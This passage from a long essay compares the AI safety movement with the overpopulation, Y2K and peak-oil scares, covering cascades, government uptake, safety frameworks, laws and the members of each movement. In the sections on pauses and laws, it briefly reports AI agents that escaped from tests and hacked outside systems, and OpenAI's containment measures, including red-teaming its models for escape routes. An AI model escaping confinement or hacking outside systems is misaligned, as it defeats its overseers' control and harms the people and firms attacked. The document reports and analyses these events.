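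LeCun has money at stake as well. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was raising $1 billion for his own venture when he warned that the AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion". His company is pursuing a different approach to AI, which would look like a poor investment if the present approach were about to produce superintelligence. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because of his shares ought to dismiss LeCun's reassurance for the same reason. It makes more sense to look at their arguments. LeCun hasn't worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, so he is less able to judge what their unreleased models can do, but he is no less able to judge whether a very capable machine would try to take control.

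### A hundred million views

More people heard Coxon's warning than any earlier one from inside the industry. Lichtenberg gives audience figures for Coxon and for two people who had resigned over similar fears.

| Author | Date | Last job | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | helped to lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | senior safety researcher at Anthropic | about 1 million in two days |
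| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | researcher at Anthropic for four months | more than 100 million within days |

Coxon was the least senior of the three, and his argument was much the same as Leike's. Hubinger's support helped to spread it. Lichtenberg thinks the public had also become more willing to hear that the industry was deadly, because it already disliked the industry. Polls showed a majority of Americans turning against data centres in February and March.

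An availability cascade may have happened next. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define this in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) as a process in which people find a belief more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. It relies on the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Two processes drive it. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a question adopt what others seem to believe. In a reputational cascade, people say what will win approval, whatever they privately think. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to set off a cascade "availability entrepreneurs", and add that their campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

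A 1992 model by the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch shows that a crowd's agreement can be weak evidence that it is right. Suppose each person has a private hunch, with a two in three chance of being right, about whether a danger is real. People announce their opinions one at a time, after hearing everyone before them. The first person follows his hunch. The second follows hers if it matches his opinion, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the first two agree, the third should join them even when his own hunch points the other way, because their two opinions together are better evidence than his one hunch. Everyone after him is in the same position.

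The chance that the first two people are both right is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9

and the chance that they are both wrong is

(1/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9

In the remaining cases they disagree, and the next two people start again. The crowd therefore ends up right with probability 5/7, or about 71 percent, whether it contains ten people or a hundred million, compared with 67 percent for a single person. If everyone had voted without hearing anyone else, the majority in a large crowd would almost certainly have been right.

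Nobody behaved foolishly in that example, and the crowd was more often right than wrong. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence against him either. Ehrlich's book sold far better after he appeared on *The Tonight Show*, but the broadcast was not evidence about the harvest in India.

Cascades can also form inside a company or a profession. More than a thousand people signed the July statement, but they could see who had already signed, so their signatures can't be counted as that many independent judgements. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He meant that each person would learn that the others were worried too. Some employees may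 have signed because their managers had, and others may have kept the same worry to themselves for years because nobody senior had voiced it. We can't tell from the number of signatures how many people were in each group.

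## How far did governments and companies take up each cause?

The overpopulation and Y2K movements had at least as much official backing as AI safety, although some people think AI safety differs from them because powerful people take it seriously. AI safety has government institutes, several laws and the signatures of company heads. The American government began a population programme three years before Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, and the White House coordinated the country's Y2K repairs. Only peak oil stayed mostly outside governments and companies. Absorption, in which governments and companies take in a movement's people, aims or methods, is therefore poor evidence that a catastrophe is coming. It still matters a great deal, because a movement with a government budget can help or hurt far more people than one without.

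### The population office

In January 1965 President Johnson promised to help deal with "the explosion in world population", as USAID, the American foreign aid agency, recalled on the fiftieth anniversary of its family planning programme. The retired general and banker William Draper and the publisher Cass Canfield were among those who had pressed him to act, according to *50 Years of U.S. International Family Planning Assistance*, a history by PAI, the advocacy group they helped to found. USAID had spent about $10.5 million on the programme by 1967 and had an Office of Population by 1969.

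Reimert Ravenholt, a doctor, ran the programme until 1979. He believed that the world had too many people and that couples would have fewer children if they could get contraceptives. PRB's *Reimert T. Ravenholt, USAID's Population Program Stalwart*, a profile by a later official of the agency, reports that if a foreign government refused his help, he paid private organisations to do the work. Staff visiting a country that banned contraceptives were to carry two suitcases, one for clothes and one for contraceptives. By about 2000 the programme he began had spent $8 billion.

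People disagree about why Ravenholt lost the job. According to the profile, he ignored orders, and his superiors no longer thought the problem was simply too many people. In *Foremost Achievements of USAID's Population Program, 1966-1979*, Ravenholt blames "religious adversaries of family planning" in the Carter administration.

The United Nations set up a trust fund for population in 1967, which became the UN Population Fund (UNFPA). It has lasted by changing its purpose. Governments agreed at a 1994 conference in Cairo to invest in people and stop pursuing demographic targets. UNFPA's *About us* now summarises the agreement as saying that "population was not the problem" and that rights and choices were the solution. The fund still supplies more donated contraceptives to poor countries than anyone else, so much of its work has outlasted the original reason for it.

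American security officials also took up the cause. Kissinger ordered a study of what population growth meant for American interests in *National Security Study Memorandum 200* (April 1974). The resulting National Security Council report, *Implications of Worldwide Population Growth For U.S. Security and Overseas Interests* (1974), named "massive famines" in the poorest regions as the most serious danger of the near future. It was more careful than Ehrlich, and said that world harvests could grow faster than the population in normal weather. It proposed that families everywhere average two children by about 2000, and that aid concentrate on the 13 countries that produced 47 percent of the world's population growth, including India, Nigeria and Brazil.

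President Ford adopted most of this in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 314* (1975), though he added that people had a right to choose the size of their families. Carter's officials kept the policy in a May 1977 memorandum, also called *Implications of Worldwide Population Growth for United States Security and Overseas Interest* (1977). The drafters had hoped that the world would have about 5.9 billion people in 2000, 500 million fewer than the 6.4 billion the United Nations expected. It had a little over 6.1 billion. Nobody can say how much the policy contributed to the gap between the United Nations projection and the actual population, since richer and better educated families were having fewer children anyway.

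Support in Washington then weakened because of domestic opposition to family planning, not because the famines had failed to come. According to the historical article *World Population Growth, Family Planning, and American Foreign Policy* (1995), this opposition forced the Reagan administration to reconsider just when family planning was most popular abroad.

### India's quotas

The gravest result came in India, where the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency in June 1975 and suspended civil liberties. Her government gave each state a quota of sterilisations. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) describes how officials filled the quotas by withholding teachers' pay until the teachers had the operation or found others who would, demanding sterilisation certificates from people who wanted ration cards or hospital treatment, and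 sometimes sending in the police.

The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), an answer to a question in the Indian parliament, reports that the government set targets of 6.7 million sterilizations over two years and officials carried out 10.8 million. In 1976–77 Madhya Pradesh carried out almost four times its quota and Delhi nearly five times. A commission of inquiry later received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

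Some foreign believers in the population problem had helped to pay for the programme, though they did not order the coercion. The World Bank gave India $66 million for it between 1972 and 1980, according to an account cited by Singh and Vincent. When Singh and Vincent compared districts with more and less coercion, they found no evidence that it had reduced fertility, but murders rose about 17 percent in the districts with the most coercion. Officials did not choose districts at random, so the murder figure could partly reflect other differences between them, though crime had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand.

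### A council that closed on time

The American government was slow to act on Y2K. A House subcommittee held the first hearing in April 1996. In February 1998, *Executive Order 13073* (Clinton, 1998) told every agency to make sure that "no critical Federal program experiences disruption" and created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, with a member from each department. Koskinen became its chair.

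The council could give orders to federal agencies but had to persuade banks and power companies. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, counted more than 25 working groups for different parts of the economy, in partnership with over 250 organisations. Congressional committees held more than 100 hearings in four years. One subcommittee issued report cards that graded each department, and Energy Department officials said the grades got their senior managers' attention. Fear of lawsuits discouraged companies from discussing faulty products, so in October 1998 Congress gave limited legal protection to companies that shared what they had found.

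Companies set up Y2K offices to list their systems, question their suppliers and certify the results. Financial regulators tried to speed this up by reminding public companies that the law required them to tell investors about serious risks. But according to the U.S. Senate committee on Y2K, companies' early disclosures, in March 1998, were disappointingly thin, and some companies left Y2K out altogether on the grounds that it posed no material threat to them.

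Nearly all of the Y2K effort then stopped. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the council stayed open only until the end of March, in case computers mishandled the leap day (Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000)). Quiggin reports that programmes officials had expected to run for years closed within months. No other movement's institutions have closed so neatly. The population agencies had no date on which they could declare the job finished, and AI safety institutes have none either.

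The Y2K effort ended so quickly that hardly anyone examined whether the money had been well spent. The official account of Australia's A$12 billion effort ran to 17 pages, and Quiggin calls it self-congratulatory.

### Why caution was the safe choice

Quiggin does not think lobbying explains the spending. Consultants profited from the alarm, but in his view they only amplified a worry that already existed. He looks instead at the choice facing a single manager or official. Suppose a system has a chance p of failing if nobody checks it, the failure would cost the organisation L, and the check costs C. The check is worth making when

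p × L > C

The official, however, compares what each mistake would cost her personally. If B is the cost to her of taking the blame for a failure, and W the cost to her of having wasted money, she will order the check when

p × B > W

Suppose a check costs $10,000, the failure it would prevent would cost $1 million, and the chance of failure is one in a thousand. The check saves $1,000 on average, for a net loss of $9,000. But the official who orders checks might lose her job over a failure, and the job is worth perhaps $200,000 to her, so skipping the check costs her $200 on average. Ordering it costs her almost nothing, because if the system works on 1 January she can credit the check. She and everyone else in her position therefore order it.

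Quiggin thinks managers' fear of lawsuits also helps explain why the scare was strongest in English-speaking countries, where people are quicker to sue. Nobody went to court afterwards over wasted money, which suggests that the officials had judged their own risks correctly. Doomsayers such as Gary North, who predicted the end of society, also unintentionally helped managers who wanted to check every machine. These managers could present themselves as moderates and treat people who wanted to check only a few machines as extremists on the other side.

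This is a convincing account of why organisations would have overspent, but officials who protect themselves by preparing for everything will sometimes be preparing for a real danger. The amount people spent on Y2K is therefore a bad measure of how dangerous it was.

Indian officials in 1976 had a crueller version of the same incentive. They could lose pay or promotion if they sterilised too few people, and those who exceeded their quotas won medals.

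Quiggin would like governments to pay somebody to argue against a consensus, just as the Catholic Church used to appoint a "devil's advocate" to argue against each proposed saint. He doubts that this would have prevented the overspending on Y2K, but thinks it might have reduced it.

### Peak oil's reports

Governments produced reports on peak oil but hardly any policy. The energy analyst Robert Hirsch led a study for the US Department of Energy, the National Energy Technology Laboratory's *Peaking of world oil production* (2005). He and his colleagues estimated how long it would take to build enough alternatives, such as more efficient vehicles and plants that make liquid fuel from coal, but did not predict when production would peak. If a crash programme began only at the peak, the world would be short of fuel for two decades or longer, according to the summary in Resilience's *Peaking of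 World Oil Production* (2005). Starting ten years earlier would still leave a shortage of about a decade, and only a programme begun twenty years before the peak might avoid one.

CounterPunch (2005), a left-wing magazine, called the report "as remarkable for its subsequent reception as for its content". For some months, the copy readers passed around was on a California high school's website. The report's most energetic champion in Congress was Roscoe Bartlett, a Maryland Republican who had trained as a scientist. He used a sixty-minute slot in the House of Representatives to go through it in a speech, *Peak Oil*.

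Two years later, the government's auditors agreed that the country needed a plan for a peak in oil production, a recommendation included in the full title of GAO's *Crude Oil* (2007). *GAO Peak Oil Study* (2007), a blog post that reprints the report's highlights, quotes the finding that there was "no coordinated federal strategy" for dealing with a peak. Most studies put the peak between 2007 and 2040. The main alternatives to oil then supplied the equivalent of about 1 percent of American oil use, and the Energy Department thought they could replace only 4 percent by 2015.

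A government could take a range of 33 years as a reason to wait. By Hirsch's reasoning it was a reason to start at once. If every year in the range was equally likely, the chance that the peak was less than twenty years away was

20 ÷ 33 ≈ 61%

so the time for a comfortable start had probably passed already. But a politician who began a crash programme would have had to pay for it immediately, against the advice of most of the oil industry, and nobody would have blamed him personally for a shortage in 2025. Quiggin's incentives had pushed Y2K officials towards action, and here they pushed the other way.

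In December 2007 the US Congress raised fuel economy standards and required more biofuel, though its members talked mainly about prices, imports and the climate rather than peak oil. In Britain, companies including Virgin, the bus operator Stagecoach and the architects Foster + Partners formed the UK Industry Taskforce on Peak Oil and Energy Security. In its 2008 and 2010 reports, both called *The Oil Crunch*, the group warned of a serious oil shortage within about five years. One member, Solarcentury, sold solar panels and so had something to gain. The British government took no major action in response, and by 2015 the price of oil had fallen by half.

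### The warnings that founded an industry

The AI industry has taken up AI safety further than any industry took up the other three causes, partly because the AI safety movement helped create the AI industry. Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that Yudkowsky's predictions "ironically inspired" Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to found the AI laboratories.

The record largely supports him. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the movement's work, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, who had already co-founded a Cambridge research centre on extinction risks, led Anthropic's first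 large investment round in 2021.

Advanced AI would probably have arrived without any of them. Google had its own AI research group by 2011, and its engineers published the design behind today's language models in 2017 for ordinary commercial and scientific reasons. So the movement is more likely to have changed who leads the industry, and perhaps how soon it grew, than whether it exists. Still, nothing similar happened in the earlier cases, and peak oil believers, for example, did not found oil companies to drill more responsibly than existing ones.

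### Safety research as part of the product

The movement's research is also part of what the companies sell. In 2017 Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted a way to give a machine a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. People look at two pieces of the machine's behaviour and say which is better. A second model learns to give each piece a score, s, so that the scores predict the choices people make:

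P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(s_B − s_A)]

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's score increases relative to the other. Training then adjusts the first model towards behaviour that scores highly.

After its basic training, a language model only continues a text, so it may answer a question with more questions. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied Christiano's method, which came from alignment research, to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which much the same training had made pleasant enough for the general public to use.

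Y2K repairs also kept products working, but they didn't make computers more powerful. An alignment technique can make AI both safer and more popular, and these effects may pull in opposite directions. The number of serious failures is roughly

failures per use × number of uses

If a technique halves a model's failure rate but makes it useful enough that people use it three times as much, total failures rise by half. The profits also pay for stronger models. Christiano has defended the research by arguing that it only modestly hastened progress and that companies would have found another way to make their models useful. That is plausible, since they had a strong commercial reason to look for one. But because of that motive, a company's spending on alignment doesn't show how much it is willing to give up for safety, and decisions that required it to give something up are better evidence.

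### Frameworks and pauses

The companies' most formal promises are their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In each, the company names dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and says how it will test for them and what protections it must have before going further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish such frameworks.

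A company can rewrite its own promise, though. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. This put into its rules the familiar argument that stopping alone would only help someone worse.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are stronger evidence because they delayed the company's work. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks), Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The eleven-day pause in September was broader and stopped evaluation of its most capable models as well as training. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it now trains such models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually search for ways to escape their confinement, and can stop a job's output within 35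 seconds of being told to.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long prepared them for nuclear plants and oil rigs. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. If the company keeps to this, a model can proceed only after someone has shown that it is safe. Previously, it usually went ahead unless someone showed that it was dangerous. The change would put more of the blame for a failure on the people who approved the model, and the prospect of similar blame made Y2K managers careful.

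But both pauses were short, and OpenAI itself decided when to end them. A model that escapes and hacks other companies also exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations, so a firm that cared nothing about extinction might have paused too.

### Institutes, then laws

Governments first took up AI safety through research. The British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it held a summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute at the same time, and Japan followed in February 2024. The countries at Bletchley signed a declaration that mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which would have been unusual language for a government document five years earlier.

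*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three institutes focused on testing advanced models and that none had any power to regulate. Britain had committed about £100 million and hired dozens of researchers, while the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Christiano, who had helped to make chatbots useful, became the American institute's head of AI safety.

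Both governments soon dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. In February 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute, and in June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The change was smaller in Britain, where the institute kept its initials, as UNFPA had, and launched a £15 million fund for alignment research five months after its renaming. The American name reflected a larger change of purpose, because the administration wanted the centre to help American companies compete and to resist foreign regulation.

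The laws that came next give officials some of the authority that the first institutes lacked. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the American laws, and The Next Web has reported on the powers officials have in Europe.

| Law | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | since January 2026 | makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers |
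| New York's RAISE Act | from 1 January 2027 | makes developers with over $500 million in revenue publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | from the start of 2027 | adds a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers |

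The New York and European laws differ more in their penalties than in their duties. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of any developer the law covers. The European limit is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers argue, according to The Next Web, that the European law's research exemption covers models that a company is still testing. That could include the agents that escaped from tests and hacked outside systems in 2026.

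The state laws depend heavily on companies' descriptions of their own risks. Companies may disclose little, as many firms did in the Y2K disclosures of March 1998, when they wrote as little as they could. The Illinois audits should help, because an outsider will check what a company says.

The movement's most frightened members want developers to stop building more powerful models, but none of these laws requires anyone to do so. Governments have adopted the movement's methods, such as testing and incident reports, more readily than they have accepted its main fear.

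### Influence or capture?

Observers disagree about whether the AI safety movement is changing AI companies or being changed by them. Some think the movement has put its people and ideas where they can do the most good. Others think the companies have captured it. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry gaining control of the officials who are supposed to restrain it, and something similar can happen to a movement if its members come to depend on the industry for pay, data and reputation.

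*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), the most detailed study of the movement from outside, found that the movement influenced people beyond it. The study is an ethnography, a close description of how a group lives and works. In it, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined four places where the movement forms its beliefs: its online forums and careers advice, its forecasting, its research and its prize competitions. These reinforce one another. For example, a student might find the subject on a forum, take a job that a careers adviser recommends, and produce research that people from the same circle fund, judge and cite. Ahmed and colleagues argue that members then spread into companies, universities and policy organisations, which ensures that their ideas keep reaching the debate.

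The population movement had grown in a similar way, with Draper and Canfield lobbying a president from outside government and officials such as Ravenholt pursuing the same aim inside it. A close network can be right, and most scientific fields begin as one, but its members can also copy one another's beliefs in a cascade, like the one that may have spread Coxon's warning. An ethnography can show that a cascade is likely, but not whether the members' beliefs are false.

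Evidence of capture comes mostly from conflicts between safety and business. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on aligning superintelligence, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Such departures suggest that the safety staff lost an argument, and they can make later arguments harder to win because the people who stay are those who object least.

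Some in the AI industry have also spent money to oppose the movement's laws. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund with more than $100 million, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York politician who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic, by contrast, supported SB 53, but that law mostly required what the leading companies already did. It can be read as a sign of the movement's influence, because it turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty, or as a sign of industry capture, because the companies had in effect set the rules themselves.

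The institutes had no legal powers, so they needed the companies' consent to examine an unreleased model, and companies might have been slower to invite back an institute that published harsh findings. Araujo and his colleagues report critics' worry that the relationship, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality, but name no case in which it did.

Independent checks would make the question easier to answer, and they are scarce. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Ten is a small number, but it is enough to rule out some possibilities. When a search finds no cases in n papers, a standard formula puts the upper limit of the 95 percent interval for the true share at

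3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

With ten papers, this is 27.8 percent, so independent checking is probably uncommon. Navaie coded the papers alone and also found that nine of the ten discussed their limitations seriously. The result doesn't show capture in particular, because researchers without company ties may also skip replication. But it does mean that outsiders often have only a company's word that its safety research works.

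The models that AI companies hold back are the best test so far of whether safety staff or commercial interests are winning. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment tests, it gave up the revenue from an October release. A safety team that wholly served the company's commercial interests could not have stopped that release. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the delay lasted only weeks. That is roughly what one would expect if safety staff can affect when a model comes out and in what condition, but not whether the company builds the next one.

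Withholding a model from the public also removes only some of the danger. Axios reported in November that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from people who use the model for fraud or hacking, but a company could still use it for AI research, which Yudkowsky and many of the companies' own employees consider the most dangerous use. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

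## Do members of these movements think and behave alike?

Peakists and people who fear AI have similar backgrounds but behave differently. Most people in both groups are educated, left-leaning white men, and many came to their beliefs by reading online. Peakists mostly prepared in private for a collapse they thought nobody could stop, while people who fear AI mostly try to change what companies and governments do. Zero Population Growth, an overpopulation group, also went into politics. Y2K attracted several groups that had little else in common.

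### Who were the peakists?

The fullest study of any of these groups is Schneider-Mayerson's book *Peak Oil* (2015). He surveyed about 1,000 peakists and later 600, and observed them for three years. He also interviewed members, read their forums and novels, and went to their gatherings, according to *Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, Peak Oil*, a review by the French sociologist Bello (2021).

More than half of the peakists had never met another one in person. Many described learning about peak oil as a shock that changed their lives. Nearly 75 percent had stockpiled goods, 53 percent drove less, 32 percent had bought a more efficient car and one in five had changed occupation. Only 11 percent had done nothing to prepare. These figures come from a review by Frank Kaminski, who shares the peakists' views. He adds that friends and relatives called them "kooks" and "crackpots", and that many of them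 therefore stopped mentioning the subject to anyone they knew.

Schneider-Mayerson found his respondents through two blogs, one by Kunstler and one by a psychologist who counselled distressed peakists. Readers of those blogs were probably gloomier than the geologists and analysts who argued over production data, so the finding that three quarters had a stockpile may not apply to all 200,000 peakists. The most dramatic behaviour was also rare, as only 26 respondents, about 4 percent of even the smaller survey, had left their partners over their beliefs.

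Schneider-Mayerson was puzzled that left-leaning people who expected a social catastrophe did so little politically. He blames a "libertarian shift" in American culture since the 1980s, which led people of every party to try to solve problems alone, and the internet, which gave them company but didn't organise them. In *Disaster Movies and the 'Peak Oil' Movement* (2013), he also blames Hollywood, arguing that disaster films encourage apocalyptic beliefs. He found that 78 percent of his respondents had seen *Independence Day*, but it was one of the most popular films of the 1990s, so the figure means little unless we know how many other Americans of the same age had seen it.

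Energy Skeptic's *Review of Schneider-Mayerson*, by a member of the peak oil movement since 2000, offers a simpler explanation. It lists peak oil task forces in San Francisco, Portland and Oakland that Schneider-Mayerson overlooked, but concedes that the movement stayed small because "there is no solution". People who believe that have no reason to lobby, regardless of which films they have seen.

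### Programmers, survivalists and churches

Historians of Y2K divide its believers into several groups. *Approaching Midnight* (Loeb, 2023) separately covers computer professionals, congressional committees, journalists and the community groups that organised local preparations. The professionals did not have to be persuaded to take Y2K seriously, because working on it was their job.

The survivalists had existed for years before they heard of the Y2K bug. Salon's *Millennium bugging out* (1998) describes how the bug brought new members to an online survivalist forum, where programmers began arguing with gun enthusiasts. So programmers and survivalists overlapped, and the same person could repair code and plan for the collapse of society.

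Some evangelical Christians had a further reason to take an interest, because they already expected the biblical end times. Few of their best-known Y2K authors knew much about computers, and Christianity Today pointed out that none of the leading Christian doomsayers was a programmer. North had a doctorate in history, and Michael Hyatt, who wrote two bestsellers on Y2K, was a publisher with a philosophy degree. Their followers responded in different ways. In *Y2K, The Apocalypse, and Evangelical Christianity*, McMinn (2001) identifies five ways in which Protestant churches interpreted the problem and three strategies they adopted. For example, some Christians stored food to share with unprepared neighbours, hoping to win converts, while others bought guns to defend their own supplies.

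Some people looked forward to the Y2K failures. *'Party Over, Oops, Out of Time'*, a 2002 essay by Philip and Harpold, describes a countercultural wing that hoped for a return to simple, self-sufficient communities and a libertarian wing that hoped national governments would fall. Many peakists likewise felt some excitement about a rural life after oil. People who fear AI may hope for a wonderful future if alignment succeeds, but they can't look forward to human extinction, so they lack one motive for wishful belief that the survivalists had.

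### The AI safety community in surveys

Much of the AI safety movement grew out of two overlapping communities, the effective altruists and the rationalists. Effective altruists try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Rationalists gathered around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think clearly. Both communities survey their members, which allows a rough comparison with members of the peak oil movement.

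| Group | People surveyed | Men | White | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peakists | about 1,000 and 600 | 75–80% | 89–91% | 56% liberal or very liberal, 7% conservative |
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 2,078 | 69% | 75% | 70% left-leaning, 4.5% right-leaning |
| Readers of the main rationalist forum, 2024 | 279 | 81% | 82% | 36% liberal, 28% libertarian, 18% social democrat, 5% conservative |

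All the respondents volunteered, and only about a quarter of the rationalists considered themselves full members of the AI alignment community. The similarity is still clear, but it is weak evidence of a shared psychology, since a survey of chess clubs might give much the same results. Both subjects are technical, and most workers in engineering, the oil industry and computing are men.

The communities recruit through ordinary channels, such as student clubs, and unusual ones, such as fan fiction. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) reports from the first meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, where there was cheap pizza and students discussed their career plans. In the rationalist survey, 22 percent of respondents said they came to the community through a long Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky wrote to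 teach his ideas about reasoning, making it the most common route.

Newcomers also feel some pressure to conform. In *The Seeker's Game*, a set of interviews from the San Francisco Bay Area, a man called Adrian recalls that rationalists gave him odd looks at parties when he brought up global consciousness. He fitted in better after he learned to keep quiet about it. One man's experience proves little, but it is consistent with the ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues. According to Navaie's summary, they found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture.

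Concern about AI extends well beyond this subculture. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, 78 percent of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for the reasoning behind Bostrom's paperclip example, and the experts who were least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas.

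The survey cannot show whether understanding the argument makes people worry, as a defender of AI safety would say, or whether worried people read more about it, as a critic could answer. An experiment could test this by teaching a random half of a group of unconcerned researchers the ideas and the best objections to them, then surveying the whole group again a few months later.

### Savings, careers and children

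In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) reports that Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, puts nothing into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a more practical reason in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), saying he wanted money he could reach quickly in a disaster. His colleague Joshua Clymer had left Columbia University after two years, partly to work on AI safety while he could still help. The economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon weren't saving for their children's college and had booked an expensive holiday.

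Only some of this behaviour comes from fear of extinction. The Korineks expected AI to make college pointless, not to kill their children, and Clymer also thought AI would take most jobs within twenty years. Everyone Marketplace interviewed admitted they might be wrong.

Giving up a pension altogether takes more confidence than most of these people claim to have. If p is the chance that the money will be useless by retirement, whether because everyone is dead or because machines have made everyone rich, then a dollar saved is worth on average

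1 − p

of what it would otherwise be worth. Someone who puts p at 10 percent should save almost as much as before. If an employer adds a dollar for each dollar the worker pays in, then even without any investment growth the pension is a good bet until p passes one half. Under a forum post titled *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a commenter answered that he did pay into his, and another argued that in America it usually still made sense.

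Becoming convinced can be painful. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, someone whose AI timeline had shortened by about twenty years within a few months wrote that it was "like receiving a terminal diagnosis". Antidepressants and counselling helped. The writer moved into AI work, threw more parties and kept saving for retirement. Clymer also compared the experience to a doctor's diagnosis. Peakists described a similar shock, but people who receive a real diagnosis react this way too.

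Changing careers is the most common large step that people in AI safety take, and a fifth of the peakists also did it. Peakists typically left ordinary jobs for ones that would be useful after the collapse. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* instead describes people who drop out of university, leave stable careers or move across the country to work on preventing the catastrophe. Others in AI want shares in the industry's companies, which are perhaps the closest equivalent to a peakist's farmland. The writer Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, that many people in AI circles believe anyone without equity in a frontier company will have no economic power in the future.

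The overpopulation movement had by far the largest effect on decisions about children, because its whole aim was for people to have fewer. In 1969 Stephanie Mills, a graduating student in California, became famous overnight for saying in her commencement speech that the most humane thing she could do was to have no children. There are anecdotes about AI affecting this decision, but little solid evidence. In the rationalist survey, 83 percent of respondents had no children, and 39 percent planned to have none or no more, while 34 percent wanted some or more. But the average respondent was 32, an age at which many educated men are still childless, and nobody asked whether AI had influenced the decision.

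### Why one group withdrew and another campaigned

If Schneider-Mayerson is right that peakists stayed out of politics because they knew one another only online, rationalists should have stayed out too. About 65 percent of those in the 2024 survey had never been to a community meetup, so they were about as isolated as the peakists. But the rationalists had an active core. In the survey, 9 percent had met a romantic partner through the community and about 13 percent had found a job or an employee through it, whereas peak oil never offered its members many jobs.

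Hope probably matters more. People who fear AI generally think somebody could prevent the catastrophe, by solving alignment or by stopping development, which gives them a reason to campaign or to work in a laboratory or government. Even Yudkowsky thinks a treaty could prevent it. The population movement lobbied for the same reason.

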